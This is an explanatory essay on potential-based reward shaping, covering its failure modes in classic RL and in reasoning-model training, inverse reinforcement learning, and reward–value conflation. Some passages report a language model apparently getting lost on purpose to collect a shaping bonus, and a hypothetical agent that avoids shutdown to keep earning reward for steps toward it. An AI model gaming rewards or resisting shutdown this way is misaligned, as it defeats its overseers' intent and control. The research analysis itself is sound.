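In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that seemed to remove the need to design a potential at all. The designer supplies any bonus, and the program learns a potential from it while the agent is learning the task. To do this it treats the negative of the bonus as a reward and learns its value function by temporal difference learning. Once this has settled,

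Φ(s, a) = −bonus(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average, and rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = bonus(s, a). The agent ends up receiving the designer's bonus in the form of a difference of potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the only correction needed was the potential's *initial* value, so that if it started at zero the agent could act on the shaped Q-values directly.

The necessity half of the theorem gives reason for suspicion. If the potential started at zero and has settled, and the agent adds nothing back, then the agent maximises the base reward plus the bonus. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.5 for each step right would again make shuttling better than reaching the goal.

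Behboudian and colleagues, a group that includes Harutyunyan, found the error. At time t the shaped Q-values differ from the true ones by the *current* potential Φₜ(s, a). The initial potential is the right correction only for the first state and action the agent encounters. They tested this on a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, γ = 0.3, and deliberately bad advice that gives a bonus of 1 for each move away from the goal. From a square next to the goal, stepping in earns 1. Repeatedly stepping away and returning earns 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, or about 1.10, so the bonus is just large enough to change which behaviour is best. In results averaged over 50 runs, the agent using the 2015 method never settled on the shortest path, and more exploration early in training didn't help. The failure had gone unnoticed because the original experiments used only good advice, which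 does speed up learning with this method.

Adding back the current potential restored the best policy, but even with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. When the bonus is positive, the learned potential starts at zero and becomes increasingly negative. The Q-values contain its earlier, less negative values, so adding back the current one subtracts more than the shaping added, and the agent avoids the recommended action.

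Their replacement leaves the reward alone. The agent learns ordinary Q-values from the base reward and, separately, the potential Φ from the advice. It then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Since Φ is the value of the *negative* bonus, subtracting it favours the advised actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the advice no longer affects which action the agent chooses, and it was never part of the Q-values. This agent found the shortest path despite the bad adviser, and with good advice it learned faster than the unadvised agent on a 20-by-20 grid and on the pole-balancing task.

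The invariance is almost trivial, because any advice is safe once the agent stops using it. Until then, how well the method works depends on how quickly the advice fades out. On the small grid, the experimenters had the advantage of already knowing which advice was good, so they faded the bad advice over 5 episodes and the good advice over 50.

### Step-by-step rewards for language models

Reinforcement learning also trains language models to reason. The model receives a question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, and a checking program awards 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The state is the question plus the text so far, an action adds more text, and the episode ends when the response is complete. The reward is very sparse because it comes only at the end, after many actions.

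A common training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), samples several responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes every part of an above-average response more likely, including its mistakes.

Step-by-step rewards, or *process rewards*, are meant to separate mistakes from useful steps. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, describe two usual sources. People can label each step as right or wrong, which is expensive, or a program can have a model finish the partial solution many times and record how often it succeeds. That success rate estimates the value function, so it is a natural potential. The shaping reward for a step is then how much the step raises or lowers the chance of a correct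 answer.

All responses to a question start from the same state. With zero potential at the end and proper discounting, their shaping rewards therefore add up to the same number, −Φ(question), which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group average. A potential can still show which steps within a response deserve credit, but it can't make one finished response better than another, and the theorem doesn't cover any bonus that does.

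### A bonus for good reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, want to reward a model for reasoning well and not only for being right. They trained a second model to judge which of two correct solutions is better organised and less repetitive, and then used its score, squeezed to lie between 0 and 1, in the reward:

r = (correct or not) × (0.8 + 0.2 × quality)

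The paper states a theorem that adding the quality bonus preserves the set of optimal policies, and derives it from potential-based shaping. The potential of a partial response is its quality score if the answer turns out to be correct. The shaping terms telescope to the finished response's score minus the bare question's score. The paper sets the question's score to zero, so the total equals the finished response's quality bonus.

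This sets the starting potential to zero, but the guarantee requires the final potential to be zero, and here the final potential is the whole bonus. Every response shares the starting potential, so its value does not affect how they rank. The table compares three responses to one question, without discounting.

| Response | Checker alone | Reward used in training | With zero potential at the end |
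|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, quality 0.9 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Correct, quality 0.4 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the checker alone, a policy that always gives either correct response is optimal, but under the training reward, only the policy that gives the response with the higher quality score is. Setting the final potential to zero would restore the tie and make the quality score useless for comparing responses. The potential also isn't a function of the state, because it depends on whether the answer will be correct, which a partial response doesn't settle. The proof in the paper's appendix uses the usual Bellman argument, but that argument assumes that each state has a fixed potential and that the final potential is zero.

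A weaker claim does hold, for a different reason. Every correct response earns at least 0.8 and every wrong one earns 0, so a model that can always produce a correct response still does best by producing one. But a real model may have to choose between styles of reasoning with different success rates, and the less accurate style can earn more. A style that is right 90% of the time with a quality of 0.1 earns 0.74 on average, while one that is right 80% of the time with a quality of 0.9 earns 0.78.

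The results of Zhang and colleagues show nothing like this. Adding the reward for good reasoning to the checker raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 27.9% to 31.8% on science and general reasoning, and from 20.4% to 24.2% on mathematics. Good reasoning may well be sensible to reward, but the reward makes it an added end. It does so intentionally, since its stated purpose is to rank correct solutions that the checker treats as equal.

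### Two papers that disclaim the guarantee

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. To test whether a crop helped, the model gives an answer before the crop and another after reasoning about the result. Each answer scores 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if unreadable, and the reward for using the tool is the second score minus the first. This is a difference of potentials with γ = 1, where a state's potential is the score of the answer the model would give there.

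Feng and colleagues state the theorem, including its requirement that the potential be zero at the end, but do not claim that it covers their method. They apply the difference in potential to whole responses after GRPO's rescaling, and the test answer only approximates the value of a state. They call the connection "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee".

The caution is justified because the method subtracts the score *after* the model's first stretch of reasoning, a point that the model's own behaviour helps to determine. If two responses both end with the right answer, one that already had it before cropping gets a difference of 0, while one that was wrong until it cropped gets 2. In principle, this makes needing the tool an added end. But the term has a small weight, 0.15 against 1 for the final answer, and a separate rule withholds the final-answer credit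 from crops that made no difference. Responses also grew shorter during training, from about 720 to 640 tokens (the word fragments in which models write). Feng and colleagues interpret this as more economical use of the tool, the opposite of what the added end would encourage.

Kim and Yun work with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. They give every step of a successful proof a score of 1. In a failed proof, steps before the first error score −0.05, and the error and all later steps score −0.1. In an appendix, they relate these scores to an ideal potential, the probability that a partial proof can still be completed, but they offer this as a way to understand the design, not as a proof of invariance.

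The scores along any single proof can be written as differences of some potential. One sets the potential of the last state to zero and works backwards, choosing each earlier value to fit the scores. This meets the condition at the end of the episode, but it works for any list of numbers. The shaping theorem also requires each state to have one potential, shared by every path through it, and the scores do not meet this requirement. A successful three-step proof scores 3 in total, so its starting state needs a potential of −3. A failed attempt at the same theorem, with its error in the second of three steps, scores −0.25, so the same starting state needs a potential of 0.25.

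Another gap between the theorem and this training method is that the theorem is about sums of rewards, and the method never computes the sum. It assigns each step's score, minus the group's average success, to the first token of that step. Kim and Yun also tried adding up later scores and got worse results. On a benchmark of competition problems, with 64 attempts per problem, their method solved 59.2%, the version with summed scores 57.5%, and training on the final verdict alone 57.9%.

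### A discount that depends on length

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, break the theorem on purpose. They cut each response into segments and estimate the potential at every boundary by making the model answer at once, several times over, and counting the correct answers. Each segment then receives credit for the final answer plus 0.3 times

γₖΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)

where γₖ shrinks from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. They acknowledge that a variable discount alters the original policy, and consider this desirable, because the base reward is indifferent to how long a response is.

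The effect is to penalize length. If a very short segment leaves the chance of success at 0.5, its shaping term is about zero. If a long one does the same, the term is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05. Of two correct responses that make the same progress, the longer one gets less reward, so brevity has become an added end. The penalty is proportional to the potential, so the model can think at length with little penalty while its chance of success is low, but loses more reward for rambling once that chance is high.

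Instead of policy invariance, Ai and colleagues prove what they call task consistency, which means that every correct response earns more in total than every incorrect one. The shaping terms of an incorrect response add up to at most their weight α, and a correct response earns at least 1 − α, so any α below 0.5 is enough. With α = 0.3, the bounds are 0.3 and 0.7. The shaping terms can still change the order among correct responses.

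Their final potential isn't zero either, but that may do little harm. If the potential of a finished response is whether its answer is right, the term left at the end is a copy of the base reward, and adding a copy doesn't change the ranking. It matters more that each segment's credit includes none of the later shaping terms, so nothing cancels. This is sound if the potential is accurate, for the same reason that an agent in the corridor could act on immediate rewards alone when the potential was V\*. But the theorem was attractive because it held even when the potential was wrong, and here a misleading estimate of the chance of success misplaces credit.

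The difference of potentials is still useful. An earlier method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning, gives a bonus at each boundary equal to the final result minus the current potential. If one correct response passes through potentials of 0.5 and 0.8 and another through 0.5 and 0.1, their bonuses total 0.7 and 1.4, so the response that got lost and recovered receives twice as much. Ai and colleagues counted how often the potential fell from one boundary to the next. These drops became steadily less frequent during training under their own method, but fluctuated and spiked late under the earlier one. They interpret the spikes as the model deliberately getting lost to get the bonus, though unstable training could also explain the counts.

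Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, SHAPE raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points over GRPO and shortened responses by about 30%. The benefit depends on how heavily long segments are discounted. When Ai and colleagues let the discount factor fall to 0.7, responses shortened by about another quarter and performance collapsed. At that rate, a long segment that raises the chance of success from 5/8 to 7/8 has a shaping term of 0.7 × 0.875 − 0.625, or about −0.01, so the model is penalized for real progress. Ai and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model cutting its reasoning short to avoid this penalty.

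## Whether invariance separates derived from added value

In most of the failures just described, the agent retained shaping reward that a correct potential would have subtracted later. This suggests using the theorem to distinguish ends from means. On this view, a shaping term that cancels out over every path gives the thing it rewards no value of its own, while a term the agent can collect without limit makes that thing an end. This is partly right, but it needs more qualifications than the theorem's simple statement suggests.

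### The case for the reading

Suppose the designers of the soccer robot had given every state in which it touches the ball a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0. Without discounting, the robot gains 1 when it makes contact and loses 1 when it breaks contact, so vibrating against the ball earns no net reward. The gain on contact still gives the robot a hint that the ball matters.

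Removing the task makes a stronger case. A familiar way to tell a means from an end is to ask whether anyone would still want it if it led to nothing else. If Alice eats vegetables only for her health, she will stop once she learns that they do her no good. The equivalent in the corridor is deleting the prize at the goal. If a potential-based term is the only reward left, every policy from B returns −Φ(B), so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. The plain bonus of 0.5 for each step right still gives the agent something to pursue, because shuttling between B and C returns 2.63, while walking into the pit returns 0.

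The invariance holds for any transition probabilities and a potential of any size. By contrast, making an end count a thousand times as much would normally change what the agent ought to do.

"Without limit" makes this reading too strict, because a one-off bonus, like the one for picking up a key, can also change the best route. The test should be whether some paths give the agent more total shaping reward than others from the same start.

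### Paperclips on the way to the goal

The theorem allows any potential, including one unrelated to the task. Suppose square A holds a paperclip, which the agent picks up when it enters. Let the potential be the number of paperclips the agent is holding, or zero once the trip is over. The state now has to include whether the agent has the paperclip. Here is a detour from B to fetch it, with γ = 0.9.

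| Step | Base reward | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|
| B → A, taking the paperclip | 0 | +0.9 |
| A → B | 0 | −0.1 |
| B → C | 0 | −0.1 |
| C → goal | 1 | −1.0 |
| *Discounted total* | 0.73 | 0 |

Walking straight to the goal returns 0.90, so the detour is worse by 0.17, with or without the shaping. If the designer valued the paperclip at 1,000, the agent would gain 900 for taking it and lose the equivalent by the end of the trip, so the detour would still be worse by 0.17.

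The theorem sorts shaping terms by how they give reward, regardless of whether they reward a real means to the goal. Paperclips therefore pass the test without being a means to the goal, while the plain bonus for stepping right fails it even though stepping right is the only way to get there.

"Derived value" is therefore the wrong name for what a potential-based term confers. A paperclip has no derived value in this task, since holding one doesn't bring the agent any closer to the prize, and the shaping doesn't create any. It rewards the agent for acquiring the paperclip and lowers the value of every state in which the agent holds it, and the two effects cancel. The reading is right only that the term adds no end. Whether the term's object was already a means depends on the base task.

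### Far-sighted and short-sighted agents

With V\* as the potential, an agent that maximizes only its next reward acts optimally in the corridor, which complicates the distinction between ends and means.

One agent has the base reward and a discount factor of 0.9. It steps from B to C because C leads to the goal. A second agent has the shaped reward and a discount factor of 0. It ignores what C leads to and steps right because that gives more immediate reward than any other move from B. For the first agent, C has derived value, while for the second, the move to C is worth making for its own sake. Both walk right from every square, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching them in the corridor.

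Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, build a training method on this trade between reward and foresight. The designer supplies a guess h at the optimal value function, and the agent trains on the reward

r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

with a discount factor of λγ. When λ is 1, this is the original task. When λ is 0, the agent considers a single step, and if h equals V\*, its reward for each action is exactly Q\*. On square B it would get 0.90 for stepping right and 0.73 for stepping left. Training raises λ step by step, so the designer's guess gradually gives way to the long-term return.

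They lower the discount factor because shaping alone doesn't make the learner rely on immediate reward. An ordinary learner with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps exploring to learn the long-term consequences of its actions, even though immediate reward is now a sufficient guide.

But a shorter horizon makes a bad guess harmful. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of ten states in which the best policy always moves right. With λ at 0.5, training still found the best policy when the guess was the value function of a randomly moving agent, because those values follow the same trend as V\*. It failed to find it when the guess was the value function of a short-sighted policy.

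The paperclip potential has the same weakness. An agent on B with a discount factor of 0 gets 0.9 for stepping left to take the paperclip and nothing for stepping right, so it steps left. It ignores the later negative rewards that would cancel the 0.9. The same reward function thus makes the paperclip worth fetching for its own sake to a short-sighted agent but not to a far-sighted one. Whether a shaping term creates an end therefore depends partly on how the agent discounts.

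In the corridor, the reward function represented the ends and the value function represented the means. Shaping puts information about the means into the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) describes an agent trained on shaped reward as learning only the offset between V\* and the potential. If the potential is V\* itself, that offset is zero, and the reward already contains all the information about where states lead.

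### Harmless terms without the potential form

A shaping term that fails the test may still add no new end. For example, doubling the base reward reinforces only what was already rewarded.

The bonus of 0.1 for each step right is a harder case. Skalse and colleagues give an exact condition for two reward functions to share their optimal policies in one particular task. There must be a function Ψ that gives every state a number such that

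E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under the old reward R₁. Here R₂ is the new reward, and Ψ turns out to be its optimal value function.

With the bonus of 0.1, requiring equality for every step right makes Ψ 1.08 on A, 1.09 on B and 1.10 on C. Stepping left from C gives 0.9 × 1.09, or about 0.98, which is below 1.10 as required, and the other steps left also meet the condition. With a bonus of 0.5, Ψ would have to be 1.85 on B and 1.50 on C. Stepping left from C would then give 0.9 × 1.85, or about 1.67, which is above 1.50, so the condition fails. Checking the condition requires knowing the corridor's layout and the size of its prize.

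The bonus of 0.1 gives rightward steps some value of their own, because shuttling between B and C returns 0.53 even if someone deletes the prize. As long as the prize is there, it outweighs the bonus, and the best policy is the one the designer wanted. It seems fair to call stepping right an added end that doesn't change the best policy in this task. Anyone who reserves the word "end" for things that do change the best policy would say the bonus adds no end. On either usage, knowing that the bonus is not potential-based doesn't settle whether it does any harm.

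Bahrpeyma lists several methods that work outside the potential form. One, from *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), accepts any bonus and corrects it only where it would change which action is best. If the bonus makes an inferior action look optimal, the method lowers the reward until the action is inferior again. If the bonus favours one of several equally good actions, the method raises the reward for the others. In the corridor with the bonus of 0.5, the correction would apply to stepping left from C. To do this, the program has to work out which actions are best in the base task while it is still learning that task.

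### What behaviour reveals about reward

The reward function was known in all these examples, but often it is what someone wants to find out. *Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. If this worked perfectly, we could infer an agent's ends from what it does.

Skalse and colleagues work out how far it can succeed. They treat each kind of data as a function of the reward. Two reward functions that produce the same data belong to one class, and no amount of such data is enough to distinguish them. These are some of their results for a single fixed environment and unlimited data.

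| What the observer has | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that preserves the optimal policies |
| A noisy expert's probability of choosing each action | Potential shaping; redistribution among outcomes |
| The Q-function | Redistribution among outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with one potential for all starting states; rewards for transitions the agent can't reach |
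| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for transitions that can't occur |

The noisy expert chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with probabilities that depend on how much better those actions are. Redistribution among outcomes means changing the rewards for an action's possible results while keeping their average the same. If a step to the right succeeds four times out of five, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for slipping has the same average as a reward of 0.8 for either result.

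An observer can learn more about the reward from a noisy expert than from a perfect one. A perfect expert in the corridor always steps right, with or without the bonus of 0.1. A noisy expert makes more mistakes when the gap between the Q-values is smaller. On B the gap is 0.17 under the base reward and about 0.12 with the bonus, so the noisy expert steps left more often with the bonus. No potential changes the gap, so the noisy expert behaves the same way with or without the paperclip potential, even if that potential assigns each paperclip a value of 1,000.

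Suppose "C is an end for this agent" means that the agent's reward function gives reward for entering C. Then watching a noisy expert in this environment can never settle whether C is an end, because a potential can add any amount of reward to the step into C and subtract it later. The observer can learn only which class the reward function belongs to, up to potential shaping and redistribution. The plain bonus for stepping right puts the reward function in a different class, and the observer can detect that difference from the expert's behaviour.

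The simplest member of a class of rewards related by potential shaping need not be the real reward function. The representative that Jenner and colleagues pick from each class has the smallest weighted sum of squares, but in the corridor it isn't the reward the designer wrote. With every move weighted equally, the designer's reward has a sum of squares of 1, all of it from the prize, while the same reward shaped with V\* has a sum of 0.72. So there is no reason to regard the smallest member as a record of anyone's ends.

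Comparing short fragments would remove the ambiguity, because someone who compares single steps sees the 0.9 for taking the paperclip without the later penalties that cancel it. This works only if people judge a step by the reward it contains and ignore what it leads to. If they judge it by how far it falls short of the best available action, the method learns that shortfall and treats it as the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this problem.

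### When the environment changes

Reward functions that are indistinguishable in one environment can come apart in another. Whether they do depends on what information the reward function uses.

A potential-based term computed from the states s and s′ that the agent actually visits still telescopes if the floor becomes slippery or someone moves a wall.

Now suppose the reward function can depend only on the state and the action. Whoever writes it has to average over the next states in advance:

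R̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) ] − Φ(s)

Averaging the shaped reward over next states doesn't change any expected return in the original environment. But the average uses that environment's transition probabilities, so the reward now depends on them. With Φ = V\*, the averaged reward is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), the *optimal advantage function*.

Suppose someone then swaps the corridor's controls, so that the "left" button moves the agent right and the "right" button moves it left. The table gives the returns from B with V\* as the potential.

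| Policy after the swap | Base reward | Shaped reward computed from s and s′ | Shaped reward attached to buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press "left" until the goal | 0.90 | 0 | −0.34 |
| Press "right" until the pit | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |

After the swap, the reward computed from the squares still favours the goal by 0.90. The reward attached to the buttons favours the pit, because it still penalises "left", which used to lead there. Pressing "right" was only ever a means of reaching the goal, but the reward function still rewards it now that it leads to the pit.

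In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) encountered this problem in rewards learned from demonstrations. Their method trains two networks against each other. The policy learns to imitate an expert, and the discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the policy's. The discriminator contains a function f(s, a), and the policy's reward is f minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the action. Once the imitation is perfect, f equals the expert's advantage function.

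Fu and colleagues call this a valid but "entangled" reward, since it judges every action by what the best policy would do in the training environment. Their remedy is to split the function inside the discriminator into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" splits the learned reward into a function g, which may depend only on the current state, and a shaping term, which is the discounted value of a function h at the next state minus its value at the current state. The paper proves that g recovers the true reward and h recovers V\*, each up to a constant, if the true reward also depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and the possible transitions link all the states together closely enough. The designer then keeps g and discards h.

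*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested this by learning a reward in one environment and training a new agent on it in another. In a small maze, the agent had to go round the left side of a wall during training and the right side during the test. In a simulated four-legged "ant", the two front legs were disabled and shrunk for the test. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

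| Reward used in the changed environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Learned, depends on state only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the reward on states and actions encouraged the agent to take its old route, which was now blocked. The state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. The ant trained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, though it scored well below an ant trained on the true reward.

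The defect didn't show when the environment stayed the same between learning the reward and testing it. On the standard ant, the state-action version scored 1,239 and the state-only version 1,089, against 1,538 for the expert. Anyone choosing between the two on these scores would have picked the state-action version, which failed when the ant's legs were changed.

Fu and colleagues warn that shaped rewards in general may not preserve the optimal policy when the dynamics change, and they state a theorem that only rewards depending on the state alone do so under every such change. Taken literally, the theorem conflicts with the 1999 result, because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a state-only reward makes it depend on the next state but still preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics. Their worked example uses a reward that depends on state and action, and the claim is correct for rewards of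 that form.

Their wider warning still holds for rewards that a program has *learned*, because data from one environment don't reveal the reward for transitions that never happen there. If pressing "right" on B always leads to C, no demonstration can establish the reward for pressing "right" on B and landing on A. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the data would be the same however an action's reward were redistributed among its outcomes, they don't constrain that action's expected reward in a new environment where its transition probabilities have changed. A designer who writes down γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) knows its value for every pair of states, including pairs the agent has never visited in succession, but an observer who infers a reward from behaviour doesn't.

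### Reward functions, not minds

The theorem therefore classifies additions to reward functions. If the agent discounts at the rate the designer assumed, a potential-based addition creates no new end in any environment, whether or not the thing it rewards is a means. Whether any other addition creates a new end depends on the task.

The classification doesn't extend to what a trained agent pursues. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) gives an example in which an agent on a grid has 13 steps, just enough to reach the goal without a detour. The reward for reaching the goal is 1. The grid also has small rewards, which the paper calls breadcrumbs, worth 1/26 each the first time the agent reaches them. Even 13 breadcrumbs would add up to only 0.5, so the best policy is to walk to the goal, wherever the breadcrumbs lie.

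Breadcrumb rewards help the agent learn when they lie along the way to the goal. When they lead to a different corner, an agent that usually takes the action it currently rates highest, and occasionally a random one, learns to follow them and gets stuck there, even though the reward function makes the goal best by a wide margin. The number of episodes it then needs to discover the goal grows exponentially with the length of the path.

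Potential-based shaping rewards cancel in the return, but the agent receives them at different times. It gets 0.9 when it takes the paperclip and loses most of that three steps later, when it enters the goal. Whether a network trained on these rewards ends up indifferent to paperclips depends on how the learning rule connects the early gain with the later loss.

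## What happens when a means is rewarded as an end

The bonus of 0.1 in the corridor was an added end that did no harm, because the prize at the goal outweighed it. But keeping the reward for a means small does not always prevent harm. Marklund and colleagues describe a task in which a small reward for the means makes the worst possible policy optimal.

### The degree of conflation

They rank policies by average reward per step over an unlimited run, without discounting. Total rewards can then grow without limit, so they measure the value of a state relative to the best achievable average, ρ:

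V\*(s) = E[ (R(x₀) − ρ) + (R(x₁) − ρ) + … ]

Here x₀ is the state s, and the later states are those the agent visits under the best policy. (Strictly, the sum is the limit of discounted sums as γ approaches 1.) A state has high relative value if starting there brings more reward than the agent collects on average.

The agent trains on a *proxy* reward R̂, which may differ from the base reward R. The proxy *conflates* reward and value if

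cR̂ + k = (1 − β)R + βV\*

for some positive number c, some number k and some β above 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k are there because rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount at every step, never changes which policy has the higher average. The *degree of conflation*, β, measures how far the proxy has moved from what a state is worth in itself towards what it leads to. At β = 1 the agent receives the value of each state as if it were reward. The degree is unique unless R and V\* are themselves the same up to scale and shift, a case they exclude.

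### Three states

The task has a common state with base reward 0, an instrumental goal with base reward −1 and a terminal goal with base reward M. In the first two states the agent can stay or move. Moving from the common state takes the agent to the instrumental goal with only a small probability ε. Moving from the instrumental goal always takes it to the terminal goal, and from there it returns to the common state whatever it does.

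Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves waits an average of 100 steps in the common state, then spends one step at each goal. It collects a total reward of 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that never leaves the common state averages 0. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, averaging −1 per step.

Now suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 at the instrumental goal instead of −1, and agrees with the base reward elsewhere. Under the proxy, staying at the instrumental goal yields 1 per step, while moving on yields 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay. Its true average reward is −1 per step, which is worse than an agent that did nothing would get.

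The proxy in this example has a degree of conflation of about 0.10. To show how the degree matters, the table sets the relative value of the common state to 0, which gives the instrumental goal a relative value of 18.63 and the terminal goal 19.81. These two values are close because an agent at the instrumental goal is one step from the terminal goal. The table also uses c = 1 and shifts the proxy so that the common state's reward is 0.

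| β | Proxy at instrumental goal | Proxy at terminal goal | Proxy average, staying | Proxy average, moving on | True average of the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | −1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 19.99 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.96 | 0.21 | −1 |
| 1 | 18.63 | 19.81 | 18.63 | 0.38 | −1 |

The best policy flips at a degree of about 0.06. The true average stays at 0.19 up to that threshold, then drops to −1.

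Marklund and colleagues prove that in this family of tasks, however small the degree of conflation β is, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the worst policy the best one under the proxy. Their proof requires M to exceed 9/β² and ε to be below β/3, but these conditions are far stricter than necessary. For small ε, the threshold for β is close to 1/M + ε, so with M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a β of about 0.002 is enough.

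This happens because no policy can spend more than about 1% of its steps at the terminal goal, so the prize of 20 adds at most 0.2 to the average reward, while the agent can spend nearly all its steps at the instrumental goal, where it collects the full proxy reward. A large prize protected against the mistake in the corridor, but here it makes the mistake worse. It raises the value of the instrumental goal, which leads to the prize, and conflation turns that value into reward.

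### The same bonus as a difference of potentials

The proxy reward of 1 came from adding a bonus of 2 for every step at the instrumental goal. Suppose the designer instead gives that state a potential Φ of 2 and every other state a potential of 0, and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward on each step. The formula has no discount factor γ because the average reward isn't discounted. The agent now gains 2 when it reaches the instrumental goal, gets nothing extra while it stays, and loses 2 when it leaves. This leaves both averages unchanged, at −1 for staying and 0.19 for moving on.

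This holds for every policy because the sum telescopes to Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀), which is at most 2. Its average over T steps therefore approaches zero as T grows.

Even V\* is harmless when used as a potential. The proxy with β = 1 gives the agent a reward of V\* at each state, and the policy that maximizes this reward is the worst one for the designer. With V\* as a potential, each correct move brings an expected reward of 0.19, while staying in the common state brings 0 and staying at the instrumental goal brings −1. Both schemes contain the same information about which states are promising, but the potential rewards a change in how promising the agent's state is, whereas the conflated proxy keeps rewarding the agent for being in a promising state that it never makes use of.

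### Which tasks are sensitive

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties behind the failure:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states offer high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Changing the example shows why each one matters. If moving from the common state always succeeded, the agent could reach the prize every third step. Under the proxy that gives 1, moving on would average 7, and the agent would have no reason to stay. If the agent couldn't stay at the instrumental goal, it couldn't collect the bonus repeatedly. And if the instrumental goal had a base reward of 0.1, staying there would lose the designer only about half the best average.

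They also sketch two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI therapist treats patients with obsessive compulsive disorder, who learn to resist a compulsion for a minute at first and then for longer. A cured patient leaves, so the cure can earn reward only once. If short periods of resistance also earn reward, the therapist may do best by prompting them forever. In the second, a person wants an agent to shut down, and the proxy gives some reward for steps towards shutting down. The agent may then do best by staying on and repeating the steps, because approaching shutdown has become an added end and shutting down would stop the agent from earning more reward for it. This differs from the usual argument that an agent would avoid shutdown because staying on helps it reach other goals.

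The theorem applies only to the three-state task, so it doesn't cover either case. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version for future work, and they think their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a faulty reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of R and V\*. The example shows that slight conflation can be ruinous, and the two properties are a plausible guide to where this happens, but nobody can yet use β to predict the damage in a realistic task.

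### Learning a reward from people's choices

Designers who write shaping terms by hand know that they are rewarding means. Conflation can also arise without anyone intending it, when a program learns the reward from people's choices. In the method that Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. The program assumes that they choose clip h over clip h′ with probability

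σ(total reward in h − total reward in h′), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

It then looks for the reward function that best fits the choices.

But people also care how a clip will continue. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 per step. One clip shows a single step to the left edge of the grid, and another shows two steps. The first has the higher total reward, −1 against −2. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will sensibly choose the second clip, but someone who thinks the grid wraps round, so that leaving on the left brings the robot out on the right, may choose the first.

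They therefore propose that people judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward in the clip plus the value they assign to its last state. Marklund and colleagues ask what the standard method learns from such people. Suppose each comparison shows two single steps from the same state s, one to x and the other to y. The person's choice depends on

[R(s) + V(x)] − [R(s) + V(y)] = V(x) − V(y)

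The program believes that it is seeing

[R̂(s) + R̂(x)] − [R̂(s) + R̂(y)] = R̂(x) − R̂(y)

With unlimited data, the program fits the choices exactly by making these differences equal. If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through others, R̂ equals V plus a constant. This is complete conflation, even though every person chose sensibly and the program made no statistical error.

A further theorem applies this to the three-state task, for people whose values are V\*. For every ε between 0 and 1, the learned reward makes the worst policy optimal if M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε = 0.01. The task is worth doing only if M is above 1, so at that ε the method fails in nearly every version worth doing.

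Unlimited data is a strong assumption here. With M = 20, people would choose a step to the terminal goal over another step at the instrumental goal about 77% of the time, which a program can estimate well. But they would choose a step to the instrumental goal over staying in the common state in all but about one case in a hundred million. No real data set would be large enough to measure that gap. The method still fails, because the worst policy becomes optimal as soon as the learned gap exceeds about 0.01.

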